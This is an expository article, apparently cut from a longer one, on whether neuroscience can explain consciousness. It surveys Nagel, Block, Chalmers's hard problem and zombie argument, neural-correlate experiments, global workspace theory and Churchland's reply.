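# Can neuroscience solve the problem of consciousness?

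## The problem of consciousness and how neuroscience studies it

The problem of consciousness is how experience, the felt side of mental life, relates to the physical workings of the brain. Philosophers have argued about versions of it for centuries, but few neuroscientists studied it before 1990. Neuroscientists can now often tell which of two pictures a person or a monkey is seeing from the firing of a few dozen brain cells. People who accept all these results still disagree about whether more of them would explain why anyone has experiences at all.

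Suppose a driver stops at a red light. Long-wavelength light reaches her eyes, and the receptors there respond in a different pattern than they would to green light. Cells in the visual areas at the back of her brain pass this difference on. She attends to the traffic light and ignores the shop sign beside it, her foot moves to the brake, and if a passenger asks why she stopped, she says that the light was red. A physiologist could in principle follow the whole chain from eye to foot. But the red also looks a certain way to her. An engineer could wire a camera to a brake so that a car stopped at red lights, and hardly anyone thinks the light would look like anything to the car.

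### Experience and access

The usual way of picking out this further thing comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). On his definition, an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. He chose bats because they are mammals, which most people believe have experiences, but they navigate by sonar, a sense humans lack. Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat, but a person who imagines having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic all day learns only what it would be like for her to behave as a bat does.

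Nagel's worry about science followed from this. Physicists came to understand lightning by setting aside how it looks to humans, so a Martian without vision could follow the theory as well as anyone. But with an experience, we want to understand what it is like for the one who has it, so setting that aside seems to take us further from the subject. Nagel thought that nobody yet had any idea how physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, could be true, but he did not conclude that it was false.

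The word "consciousness" also covers something less puzzling. In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, Ned Block (1995) called consciousness a mongrel concept and compared the confusion about it to one in seventeenth-century Florence, where experimenters used one word for both heat and temperature. They found source A hotter than source B when they measured by melting paraffin, but cooler when they measured by melting ice.

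To fix this, Block split the concept in two. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, in Nagel's sense. Block admitted that he could not define it without circularity and could only point to examples, such as having a pain or hearing a sound as coming from the left. A mental state is access-conscious if its content is available for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block did not require the speech condition, because he wanted to leave room for chimpanzees. The driver's perception of the red light is access-conscious because she can use it to conclude that the cross traffic has green, to brake, and to tell her passenger that the light is red.

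Block's main example of the problems caused by confusing the two kinds of consciousness was blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, often say they see nothing in part of their visual field. If an experimenter flashes a line there and makes them guess whether it was vertical or horizontal, some of them are reliably right. Without such prompting, they do not use the information. Several writers had concluded that the function of consciousness must be to make information available for reasoning and action, since these patients lack both the consciousness and the availability. Block replied that the patients seem to lack both kinds of consciousness, so a failure of access would explain what they cannot do, whether or not experience has a function of its own.

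Block acknowledged that any real cases of one kind of consciousness without the other would be controversial, and Kobes (1995), in *Access and what it is like*, denied that Block's examples showed one occurring without the other. Having two concepts also doesn't establish that there are two things. Block (1996), in *How Not To Find the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, compared them to water and H2O, which are different concepts of the same substance.

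### The hard problem and the explanatory gap

David Chalmers, in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), sorted the problems of consciousness along similar lines. The easy problems are to explain how a system discriminates stimuli and reacts to them, brings information together, reports its own states, focuses attention, controls its behaviour deliberately, and differs between waking and sleep. They are only relatively easy, and he expected the details to take a century or two. They are easy because each concerns how some function is performed, and researchers know that a solution would describe a mechanism that performs it. For example, a description of the mechanism that produces the driver's words "the light was red" would explain most of her ability to report.

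The hard problem is why experience accompanies these functions. When the driver's visual system sorts the wavelengths, why does she have a sensation of vivid red? Chalmers asked why the sorting doesn't go on "in the dark", with no inner feel, and argued that no account of the functions alone could answer this.

He took the term "explanatory gap" from Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Levine compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres. C-fibres are a type of nerve fibre, and in these discussions they stand for whatever the right physical process turns out to be. People first knew heat by what it does, such as making the mercury in a thermometer expand. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could do those things, which leaves nothing more to explain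 about heat. The firing of C-fibres can also explain what pain does. When a pin breaks the skin, nerve endings excite the fibres, and the person pulls away. But people also use "pain" to mean something that feels a certain way, and nothing about the fibres seems to explain why their firing should feel that way rather than another.

Levine made the point again using colour. If R is the full physical account of seeing red and G is the full physical account of seeing green, it seems just as easy to imagine that G underlies the look of a ripe apple as that R does. So R does not seem to explain why the apple looks the way it does rather than the way a cucumber does.

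The philosopher Saul Kripke had used a similar intuition to argue that pain cannot be a physical process. Levine thought that this went too far. He argued only for a gap in what people can explain, and granted that materialism, the view that everything is physical, might still be true. But the gap creates a problem for experiments. Suppose that experimenters find C-fibres firing whenever human beings are in pain, and then meet aliens who show every outward sign of pain but whose nervous systems run on hydraulic valves. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres, in which case the aliens feel none, or it might be either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of valves, in which case they do. Both hypotheses fit all the human data, and Levine could not see what further evidence would decide between them.

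### The search for neural correlates

Some biologists wanted to study consciousness anyway. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, quote a 1902 article in which Minot hoped to convince readers that it was time "to take up consciousness as a strictly biological problem". In 1990, Francis Crick, who had helped to discover the structure of DNA, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch complained that most work on the brain still made no reference to consciousness.

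In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, Crick and Koch (1990) set aside most of the philosophy. They declined to define consciousness precisely, because a definition at that stage would probably mislead, and they postponed the question of whether one person sees the same red as another. They assumed that at any moment some active processes in the brain correlate with consciousness while others do not, and asked what the difference is. This meant asking where the relevant cells are, whether they are of a particular type, and what, if anything, is special about their connections or the way they fire. On firing, they guessed that the cells synchronize at around 40 to 70 hertz. Crick and Koch proposed to start with vision, which is fairly similar in humans and monkeys and which physiologists had already studied closely. They were betting that one mechanism, or a few, would turn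 out to underlie pain and other forms of consciousness as well.

The standard definition of a neural correlate of consciousness (NCC) is now the minimal set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular conscious experience. "Sufficient" means that when the mechanisms are at work, the experience occurs. "Minimal" rules out the whole brain, which is no doubt sufficient but too broad to be informative. *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness* quotes a later, more formal version from Chalmers. It requires a minimal neural system N whose states map onto states of consciousness, such that a given state of N suffices, under conditions C, for the corresponding conscious state. The conditions C cover background requirements such as a working blood supply. Crick and Koch made much the same point when they said that locating consciousness in the midbrain system that activates the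 cortex is a little like mistaking the electrical supply for the characteristic part of a television set.

The basic method for finding a correlate is contrastive analysis, which *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* credits to the psychologist Bernard Baars. The experimenter holds the stimulus fixed and compares brain activity in trials where people see it with activity in trials where they miss it.

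Masking is one way to stop people from seeing a picture they are shown. Vanhoyland, Janssen and Theys (2025), in *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex*, recorded from neurons in four neurosurgical patients, using electrodes in a region towards the back and side of the brain that responds to shapes and objects. They showed a picture for 16 milliseconds, left a blank gap of varying length, and then showed a patterned mask for a quarter of a second. When the gap is short, the mask tends to stop the patient from perceiving the picture, and the patient fails to report it. When patients perceived the picture, cells tuned to that kind of picture responded 59 per cent more strongly at one recording site and 42 per cent more strongly at another than when patients missed it.

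Longer gaps make the picture easier to see, which weakens the design because the seen and missed trials differ, on average, in what was on the screen as well as in what the patient saw. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, regard this as a possible confound in masking studies generally. They describe a move towards stimuli so faint that a person notices the same one on some trials and misses it on others. Vanhoyland and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by comparing seen and missed trials within bands of similar gap length. In the middle band, the cells at both sites still fired more for pictures that the patients had seen, but at one site the difference appeared in no other band.

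Binocular rivalry avoids the difficulty. If one eye is shown a picture of a face and the other a picture of a place, the person sees the face for a few seconds, then the place, then the face again, rather than a blend of the two, even though the pictures stay the same. Vanhoyland and colleagues trained a program to distinguish the two pictures using the firing of the cells. At three recording sites, it identified the picture the patient would see next about a second and a half before the patient pressed a button to report the switch, though some of that lead is presumably the time it takes to notice a change and press.

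Hesse and Tsao (2020), in *A new no-report paradigm*, recount earlier experiments in which monkeys released a lever to report what they saw. About 20 per cent of cells in the primary visual cortex changed their firing with what the monkeys reported seeing, compared with 90 per cent in the inferotemporal cortex, a much later stage of visual processing. Crick and Koch had hoped to find this kind of difference.

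However, a difference between seen and missed trials need not be the correlate itself. Stockart and colleagues note that a person may see a stimulus because she happened to be more alert when it appeared, in which case the recording may pick up a cause of the experience. It may also pick up an effect, such as preparing to report what she saw. To remove the need for a report, Hesse and Tsao put a jumping dot in each eye's picture, let two monkeys follow a dot with their eyes, and inferred the percept from which dot they followed. In human volunteers who also pressed buttons, the inference matched the report 93 per cent of the time. Without any report, the activity of 57 per cent of the selective cells in one part of the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, and 73 per cent in a more advanced part, changed with the percept. The same cells also carried information about the picture that the monkey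 was not seeing, which makes it unlikely that this region contains a distinct set of cells devoted to consciousness alone.

Stockart and colleagues find that more than thirty years of such experiments have produced no consensus even on whether the correlates include the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Cleeremans and colleagues cite a count of over 200 distinct approaches to explaining consciousness. Even if everyone agreed on which cells were the correlates, Levine's question about the apple and the cucumber would remain, and it is far from obvious that another recording would help answer it.

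### Questions of fact and questions of meaning

Some questions are empirical and others are conceptual. How many bachelors live in a building is an empirical question, which a researcher can answer by knocking on doors. Whether a widower is a bachelor is a conceptual question. Interviewing widowers would not settle it, because the only thing in doubt is what the word "bachelor" covers. Philosophers draw a matching distinction between sentences. *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives "Ophthalmologists are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, which anyone who understands the words seems able to recognize as true. "Ophthalmologists are rich" is synthetic, because knowing whether it is true also requires knowing something about the world.

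Blindsight raises both empirical and conceptual questions. How often a patient guesses right is an empirical question. Whether reliable guessing counts as a kind of seeing seems more conceptual, like the case of the widower. Much of the disagreement about what neuroscience can contribute to the problem of consciousness is over whether the hard problem is empirical or conceptual. If it is empirical, a future experiment may solve it. More data will not settle a conceptual problem, though clearer thinking might.

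Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can keep the two sorts apart. W. V. O. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, called the belief in a fundamental divide between truths of meaning and truths of fact a dogma, and expected that giving it up would blur the supposed boundary between metaphysics and natural science. If he was right, a discovery about the brain might reasonably change what people mean by "experience", and there may be no sharp point at which scientists stop reporting facts and start revising the language.

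Philosophers and scientists have given six main answers to the question whether neuroscience can solve the problem:

- Neuroscientists can discover the laws that connect brain processes with experiences, but they cannot explain why those processes come with experience at all.
- A complete explanation of what the brain does, including how people come to report and think about their experiences, will leave nothing over to explain.
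- Experience as philosophers describe it is an illusion, and the task for science is to explain why people are so sure that they have it.
- An experience simply is a brain process, just as heat is the motion of molecules, and nobody has to explain why a thing is identical with itself.
- Scientists should start from the features of experience and work out what a physical system must be like to have them, as the proponents of integrated information theory do.
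- The question rests on a confusion about words, and once philosophers have cleared it up there will be nothing left for an experiment to answer.

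## The view that neuroscience finds laws of consciousness but cannot explain it

David Chalmers expects neuroscientists to solve the easy problems and to find which brain processes go with which experiences. He thinks they may even discover laws that would let them predict what someone is experiencing. But he denies that even a complete physical account of the brain would explain why its processes come with experience at all.

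### The argument from structure and function

Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, put his reasoning in three lines:

- Physical accounts explain at most structure and function.
- Explaining structure and function does not suffice to explain consciousness.
- So no physical account can explain consciousness.

A structure here is an arrangement in space and time, and a function is a causal role in producing a system's behaviour. A physical account of the driver's brain describes its parts and how they affect one another. From that account, someone could work out larger structures, such as the wiring between two areas, and their functions, such as moving her foot to the brake. Chalmers argued that nobody could work out anything else from it, because facts about structure and dynamics imply only further facts about structure and dynamics.

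Chalmers thought that new physics would not explain consciousness either. Roger Penrose had suggested that mathematical insight depends on processes that no algorithm could reproduce. Chalmers replied that, if this were true, it would help explain mathematical reasoning but leave open why those processes come with experience.

To show that explaining functions is not enough, Chalmers compared experience with the gene. A gene is whatever stores hereditary information and passes it on, so biologists explained the gene when they showed how DNA does this. Someone who accepted their account but complained that it did not explain how DNA is a gene would be misusing the word. Chalmers holds that someone who accepts a full account of how the driver's brain sorts wavelengths and produces her report can still ask why she experiences red without making that mistake. He treats life, like the gene, as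 a matter of functions, so he thinks the old doubt that physics could explain life is no precedent for doubts about consciousness.

Chalmers calls this a conceptual point, which further work on the brain will not affect. This means experiments cannot refute his view, but it also makes the view depend on a claim about what "experience" means. His opponents dispute that claim. Some of them think that an experience, like a gene, is whatever performs a certain function, and that the further question seems sensible only because nobody yet has a full account of that function.

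### The zombie argument

Chalmers also argues for a stronger conclusion, that experience is not physical. A philosophical zombie is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that has no experience. The driver's zombie twin brakes at the light and says that it was red, but the light does not look like anything to her. The argument has three steps:

- Zombies are conceivable.
- If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
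- If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.

The argument requires only that zombies be possible, not that they exist or that the laws of nature allow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains the last step with an image from Saul Kripke, in which God creates the whole physical universe. If zombies are possible, God would have to do something more to give anyone in that universe experiences, so experience must be something beyond the physical.

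The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts something as conceivable only if reasoning alone cannot rule it out. Under a looser standard, people can conceive of impossible things. For example, someone who understands what a circle is, but doesn't know that the ratio of its circumference to its diameter is irrational, can conceive of the ratio being rational. A looser standard therefore makes it easier to accept that zombies are conceivable, but harder to infer from this that they are possible.

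Chalmers argues that reasoning alone cannot rule out zombies, which are physical duplicates of conscious people but have no experience. In one of his arguments, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, a population of tiny people takes over the work of someone's brain, each doing the job of one neuron and passing signals to the others by phone. The reader doesn't have to be sure that this system has no experience, only to agree that the question is open. If it is, it is hard to see why replacing the tiny people with neurons would settle it.

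Proponents of the rival views get off at different points:

- Functionalists and illusionists deny that zombies are conceivable. Daniel Dennett thought that people who claim to imagine zombies haven't imagined them thoroughly enough. On his view consciousness is a huge collection of capacities for handling information, and anyone who pictures all of them at work has pictured a conscious being.
- Identity theorists mostly grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that they are possible. Proponents of integrated information theory must also deny that they are possible, if they mean it literally when they call experience identical with integrated information, because a duplicate brain would integrate just as much.
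- Philosophers who blame a confusion about words doubt that the zombie story makes sense in the first place. Some of them argue that words have meaning only if other people can check their use, which nobody could do with a word for something that makes no difference to behaviour.

Daniel Stoljar has another objection, which almost any kind of physicalist could use. He argues that people probably don't yet know all the relevant physical facts. If so, they cannot properly conceive of a duplicate that shares those facts but lacks experience.

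The claim that neuroscience cannot explain consciousness can survive without the full zombie argument. Chalmers points out that identity theorists who admit an explanatory gap also admit that nobody can derive the connection between brain and experience from physics, so they too must treat it as basic in their explanations. But if zombies are not even conceivable, his position is in serious trouble, because a sufficiently good reasoner could then derive the facts about experience from the physical facts.

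The philosopher Philip Goff argues in *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*, an opinion article for Scientific American, that if people can imagine human behaviour without the usual experience, they should also be able to imagine creatures who behave exactly as humans do but feel pleasure where humans feel pain, and pain where humans feel pleasure. Such a creature would feel pleasure when stabbed, and that pleasure would make it scream and run away. Goff thinks that anyone who accepts the idea of zombies has to accept this one too, even though it sounds like nonsense.

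Evolution does not explain why humans are not like this. Natural selection favours pain at an injury only if pain leads animals to avoid injuries, and in the inverted creatures pleasure would have that effect. Goff responds by looking for new laws of nature that would make feelings match behaviour. He acknowledges that others will take the example as proof that Dennett was right to reject the division between feelings and behaviour. The example does seem to be a good reason to distrust the intuition about zombies.

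### What a 40-hertz rhythm would explain

Chalmers used Crick and Koch's 1990 theory to show how his argument applies to real neuroscience. Crick and Koch started from the binding problem. When a friend talks to you, cells in one visual area respond to the movement of his face, cells in another to its colour, and cells in the auditory cortex to his words, but you perceive one person. The brain cannot keep a separate cell for every possible combination of shape, colour, movement and position, because there are far too many. So it needs some way to mark scattered cells as belonging together for the moment.

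Crick and Koch proposed that it does so by timing. When you attend to your friend, the cells that respond to him fire in step, at between about 35 and 75 cycles a second, a rhythm usually called the 40-hertz oscillation. The most telling evidence came from the visual cortex of cats. Experimenters recorded from two neurons about seven millimetres apart and found that their rhythms matched more closely when a single bar moved across the cat's view than when two shorter bars did. Most of the cats in such experiments were lightly anaesthetised, so nobody knew what they were aware of, although similar rhythms had been found in alert cats. Crick and Koch also suggested that the rhythm activates working memory, which holds a few items for some seconds, but they called this an attractive possibility with no experimental support.

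If all of this had turned out to be true, neuroscientists could have explained how the brain treats the friend's face and voice as one thing, and how it keeps track of him long enough to produce an answer. Chalmers agreed that this would be valuable, but he objected that Crick and Koch had never addressed why binding and storing information should come with experience. Learning that the brain does its binding at 40 hertz doesn't answer that question, and the frequency would be a minor detail in any answer. He also asked whether the brain might bind information that never becomes conscious, in which case the rhythm would not even be a good correlate of consciousness.

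In a 1992 interview that Chalmers quotes, Koch proposed to "forget about the really difficult aspects, like subjective feelings", because they might have no scientific solution.

Crick and Koch (2003) no longer thought that synchronized firing was sufficient for consciousness. They instead described coalitions of neurons that compete with one another, with the winning coalition embodying what the person is conscious of. Synchrony might help a newly formed coalition win, but the coalition may not need it afterward. They called it fruitless to approach the hard problem head-on, and hoped that a causal explanation of the neural correlate would make the problem clearer.

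Chalmers's criticism applies equally to the new version, since one can ask why a winning coalition should feel like anything. He can raise the same objection to any later theory, so the 40-hertz case illustrates his argument but adds no independent evidence for it.

### Basic laws of experience

Chalmers proposed that scientists accept experience as a basic feature of the world and look for psychophysical laws, which connect physical processes with experiences. Physicists had done something similar in the nineteenth century, when they could not explain electromagnetism by the mechanical processes in their existing theories, so James Clerk Maxwell and others accepted charge and electromagnetic forces as new basic features. Psychophysical laws would add to physics without changing it. Chalmers called his position naturalistic dualism. It is dualist because it treats experience as something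 additional to the physical, and naturalistic because it holds that experience obeys laws like everything else.

He suggested three principles. The first is that the structure of a person's experience matches the structure of the information she can use to control her behaviour. Colour experiences, for instance, vary in three ways (hue, saturation and intensity), and the visual system analyses light along three axes. So a neuroscientist who assumes the principle can explain why colours resemble and differ from one another as they do. But the principle does not answer Levine's question about the apple and the cucumber, because the structure would stay the same if red and green changed places.

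The second principle is that two systems with the same fine-grained causal organization have the same experiences, even if one is made of neurons and the other of silicon chips. To support it, Chalmers asks what would follow if it were false. A person might then see red where her silicon counterpart sees blue. If her neurons were replaced with chips a few at a time, there would have to be two systems along the way that differ in less than a tenth of their parts but have different experiences. If the silicon equivalent of the neural circuit in which they differ were installed beside it, with a switch between the two, each flip would change her experience from red to blue or back again. But she could never notice, because the chips do exactly what the neurons did, and noticing would require some difference in what her brain does. Chalmers thinks it is too implausible that her experiences could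 change like this while she was paying attention, although he admits that it is logically coherent.

His third principle, which he calls extremely speculative, is that information has both a physical and an experiential aspect. If so, even a thermostat might have some very simple experience.

All of this differs considerably from ordinary neuroscience. The argument about the switch is a thought experiment, and nobody could learn anything by performing it, since the person would give the same reports whether or not the principle is true. Chalmers concedes that conclusive tests are impossible because experimenters cannot directly observe anyone else's experience. He expects researchers to rely partly on simplicity and on consistency with what they know from their own experience.

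Mills (1996), in *Giving up on the hard problem of consciousness*, argues that researchers would not solve the hard problem even if they found the right laws. He agrees with Chalmers that no reductive account can succeed, but thinks Chalmers's alternative also fails because it treats the relation between physical processes and experience as fundamental instead of explaining it. Mills concludes that the hard problem is insoluble, but he does not think this makes consciousness any less a part of nature.

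Chalmers had anticipated some of this. He granted that his approach does not, in a sense, explain why there is experience at all, and answered that physics does not explain why there is matter either. That seems a reasonable defence of the laws as science, but it is a weaker answer to his own question. He had asked why the sorting of wavelengths comes with a sensation of red, and saying that a basic law connects them gives no further reason. Crick and Koch could also have said that a basic law connects binding with experience. Chalmers might have objected that such a law was too complicated to be basic, but it would have answered his question as well as his own laws do.

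### Whether a law is already an explanation

Schurger and Graziano (2022), in *Consciousness explained or described?*, make a similar complaint about most of the theories that neuroscientists now discuss. By their definitions, a theory explains and a law only describes. Their model of a law is Newton's equation for gravity,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between two masses m₁ and m₂, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. With it Newton could make excellent predictions, but he had no account of what could pass from one mass to the other and exert the force. In their view nobody explained gravity until Einstein suggested that space-time can curve. They also give a homelier case. It is true and useful to know that heating milk reduces the risk of disease, but the explanation is that the microorganisms responsible cannot tolerate the heat.

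According to global neuronal workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Schurger and Graziano accept that the theory explains the attentional blink well, in which people miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. But blinking one's eyes also has a large effect on what one sees, and explaining eye blinking would not explain visual consciousness. The step from broadcasting to experience remains what they call a leap of faith. They find the same leap in integrated information theory and in higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the person represents herself as being in it. They make an exception for attention schema theory, which Graziano developed and which aims to explain why people believe they have experience.

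They deliberately stay out of the philosophical debate about what an explanation is, but their conclusion depends on what counts as one. In the mid-twentieth century the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that to explain an event is to show that it follows from general laws and the particular circumstances. By that standard Newton explained a great deal. His laws of motion and gravity, together with the moon's position and speed, imply that the moon stays in orbit, and the same laws cover tides and falling apples. Newton's laws do not explain why masses attract each other, but Einstein's theory has a similar limit. Physicists can use it to calculate how mass curves space-time, but it does not explain why mass does so.

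Hempel's standard is too loose as it stands. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the sun's elevation, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Still, the examples of gravity and milk suggest that laws and theories differ in depth, and that citing a law can adequately explain the cases that fall under it.

So a neuroscientist with a good psychophysical law could explain that the driver is seeing red rather than green because her brain is in a state that the law pairs with red, but could not explain why the law holds. Finding such a law would still be an achievement if, like Newton's, it covered many cases with a simple rule. A long list that paired one pattern of firing with red and another with the smell of coffee would also allow predictions, but it would explain almost nothing. The neural correlates that experimenters have found so far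 are much more like items on such a list. Integrated information theory at least offers a general formula, though Schurger and Graziano observe that its mathematics is vastly more complex than Newton's.

### Deeper pessimism

Chalmers thinks people could find the laws, but in 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that human minds are "cognitively closed" to the solution, roughly as a monkey's mind is closed to particle physics. He thought that some natural property of the brain explains experience, but that people cannot form the concepts needed to understand it. Chalmers calls such pessimism premature, because researchers have barely begun to look for explanations that take experience as basic. It is also hard to find evidence for McGinn's view, because a long run of failures could equally mean that the problem is just very difficult.

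Goff blames the way science began, arguing in Scientific American that Galileo designed physical science to exclude consciousness. Galileo wanted to describe nature mathematically, and he held that colours, tastes and smells exist in the perceiver and not in the objects. If physicists succeeded because they set these qualities aside, their success is no reason to expect them to explain the qualities too. This is a fair reply to the argument that science will explain experience because it has explained everything else, but it doesn't show that the exclusion has to be permanent. Maxwell's generation added to the list of the world's basic features when they needed to, and Chalmers wants to do so again.

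In *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation*, Love (2026) argues this would not help. Like Nagel, he holds that science leaves out every particular point of view and that an experience cannot be separated from one. He concludes that the hard problem is a category error, and that scientists can no more solve it than they can discover the meaning of life. They can still study neural correlates and what happens to experience under anaesthesia, just as pollsters can find out what people think the meaning of life is. He asks how anyone could state, test or confirm a psychophysical law, and from what perspective.

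Love recommends replacing "consciousness" with "the Meaning of Life" and seeing whether the result is absurd. He tries this on the title of a paper by Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory, and gets "The Meaning of Life as Integrated Information". But replacing "digestion" in the title "Digestion as the Breakdown of Food" also gives an absurd result, so the test can't be used to distinguish good science from bad unless one already agrees that consciousness and the meaning of life belong together.

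In his main argument, Love also moves quickly from the premise that an experience belongs to one person to the conclusion that nobody else can study it scientifically. Only the patient feels her pain, but doctors can ask her about it, and anyone can check what she answered. Love notes that self-report is still the gold standard in pain research, and that no biological marker can prove or disprove another person's pain. This seriously limits how well researchers can measure experience and makes psychophysical laws hard to test, but it does not show that testing them is impossible.

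DeBrota and List (2026), in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism*, give a more exact version of the worry. While writing the paper, Christian List could truly say "I am seeing a beige computer screen." Most of his readers could not. That Christian List was seeing such a screen, on the other hand, is true from everyone's standpoint. They argue that the following three claims cannot all be true:

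- For each conscious subject, reality includes some irreducibly first-personal facts, such as the one that List expressed with "I".
- There is more than one conscious subject.
- Reality is a single coherent world, made up of facts that hold absolutely and not just relative to someone.

If List's fact and a reader's fact both hold absolutely in one world, that world contains both "I am seeing a beige screen" and "I am not", which is incoherent. Any two of the claims are consistent. DeBrota and List think Chalmers's dualism leaves out the same thing as physicalism. An outside observer could list every experience and every physical fact in the world, and a reader still could not tell from the list which person she is.

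Someone who wants to keep first-personal facts and believes that other people are conscious must give up part of the third claim. She can say that such facts hold only relative to a subject, that the world is a collection of fragments that don't fit together, or that each subject has a world of her own. DeBrota and List admit that all three options have serious drawbacks. They also have doubts about making the facts relative, because it is true from everyone's standpoint that List sees beige relative to List, so the first-personal fact seems to have disappeared again.

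Most philosophers in the analytic tradition reject the first claim instead. They hold that "I am seeing a beige screen" is just List's way of stating a fact that anyone else could state using his name. A complete map of a city does not show which spot is "here" for the person holding it, and few people would conclude that it leaves out part of the city. Even if there are first-personal facts, it is not clear that they make the hard problem hard, because the driver at the red light can know which person she is and still wonder why red looks to her the way it does.

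## The view that explaining what the brain does will leave nothing over

Many neuroscientists think Chalmers is wrong about where the difficulty lies. They expect nearly all the work to be in solving the problems he called easy. They think that once researchers have explained how a brain selects information, retains it and uses it to act and speak, no further problem will remain. Philosophy Now's *What Hard Problem?* compares consciousness with the heart. Once biologists have explained how the heart works and how it evolved, it is hard to see what else they could ask about it.

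Anyone who holds this view needs some idea of what the finished explanation would look like. The most developed candidate is global neuronal workspace theory. Bernard Baars proposed the workspace in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux and their colleagues later worked out how networks of neurons could produce one.

### From unconscious processing to broadcast

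According to the theory, most of what the brain does is unconscious. As the driver nears the junction, separate networks analyse the colour of the light, the lettering on the shop sign and the sound of her passenger's voice, all at once and without her noticing. Such networks can do surprisingly sophisticated things. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, reviewing Dehaene's *Consciousness and the Brain* in the London Review of Books, describes experiments in which words flashed past too briefly for people to notice them. Their brains still responded differently to an incongruous phrase such as "very happy war" than to "not happy war".

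Dehaene thinks the networks compete because people can be conscious of only about one thing at a time. *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access* lists what visual information needs to win. Cells in the visual cortex must represent it explicitly in their firing, and that firing must be strong enough and last long enough to reach a wider network that includes the prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head. Attention amplifies some signals at the expense of others, so a driver watching the traffic light may never become aware of the shop sign.

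The connections between the visual areas and this wider network run in both directions. When cells in the wider network receive a signal, they send signals back to strengthen the activity that excited them, and the stronger activity then excites them more. Above a certain threshold, the loop suddenly begins to sustain itself, a change Dehaene and Changeux call "ignition". In the computer simulation they describe in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, a very brief stimulus produced only a short pulse in the two areas nearest the input. A stimulus that lasted past a threshold also set off firing in two higher areas, and the activity then reverberated between the higher and lower areas. During ignition, only the cells in the network that code for one object become active, and they suppress the cells that code for its rivals.

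Ignition results in broadcast. Block, who does not accept the theory, describes broadcast in *Comparing the Major Theories of Consciousness* (2009) in terms of supply and consumption. Perceptual systems supply information, and the systems for reasoning, deciding, remembering and reporting consume it. After ignition, all the consuming systems can use the information that the light is red, so the driver can brake, tell her passenger why, and remember the light an hour later. Dehaene calls this global availability "precisely what we subjectively experience as a conscious state" (quoted in *Are we ever aware of concepts?*), rather than adding experience as a further step.

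On this theory, consciousness also has a use. If a tone comes immediately before a puff of air to the eye, people learn to blink at the tone without being aware of the connection. If there is a gap between the two, they learn only if they are aware of the connection, presumably because they have to keep the tone in mind until the puff arrives.

### A test of ignition

If ignition happens, brain activity should jump rather than grow smoothly as a stimulus becomes easier to see, and the jump should come fairly late. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, looked for this jump in twelve volunteers. They showed a digit for 16 milliseconds, then a mask made of letters, which appeared 16 to 100 milliseconds after the digit did. On each trial the volunteers judged whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, then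 moved a cursor along a scale from "not seen" to "maximal visibility". The researchers recorded the brain's response with electrodes on the scalp and subtracted the response to the mask alone.

The ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and the share of digits that the volunteers saw rose sharply as the delay increased from 33 to 66 milliseconds. Two of the early brain waves barely changed with the delay. Others grew as the delay increased, but without the same jump. Only a late wave called the P3 rose in the same S-shaped curve as the ratings, and the responses to different delays separated sharply about 270 to 300 milliseconds after the digit. The researchers traced the P3 to a broad network that included prefrontal and parietal areas. Visual areas became active again at the same time, as one would expect if signals were returning from the front of the brain.

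To hold the stimulus fixed, Del Cul and colleagues made a second comparison using only the trials with a 50-millisecond delay. Nine of the volunteers had enough seen and unseen digits at that delay. Their brain responses to seen and unseen digits were the same until about 270 milliseconds, when the response to seen digits became larger. Unseen digits also produced a weak version of the late wave, and volunteers who denied seeing a digit could still compare it with five more accurately than chance. So, on this theory, consciousness requires activity in the higher areas to become strong enough to sustain itself.

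These results fit ignition well. But the volunteers had to judge and rate the digit on every trial, so the late wave may have more to do with preparing those responses than with seeing the digit. Researchers still dispute this. *Emergent flow theory* treats the workspace theory as compatible with its own proposal, but accepts the wave only as a sign of access in tasks that require a report.

### Dehaene's prediction and Churchland's charge

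Chalmers could accept the whole mechanism and still ask why broadcast information comes with experience. In reply, Dehaene predicts that the hard problem will fade away once neuroscience and computer simulations have trained people's intuitions. He expects the idea of an experience that plays no part in processing information to seem as outdated then as vitalism, the doctrine that physics and chemistry cannot fully explain life.

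This is a prediction about what people will find puzzling, and it could come true for bad reasons, such as people getting tired of the question. Optimists therefore also need an argument that people's current puzzlement is misleading.

In *The Hornswoggle Problem* (to hornswoggle people is to trick them), the philosopher Patricia Churchland (1996) charged that the hard problem rests on an argument from ignorance, which moves from "we do not understand this" to "science can never explain this". She had heard an unusual rapping in the woods one night and did not know what caused it. It did not follow that the cause was otherworldly, and for all she knew a raccoon was gnawing on the compost bin. Churchland thought that adding "I cannot imagine how anyone could explain it" does not help the argument, because that is only a fact about the speaker.

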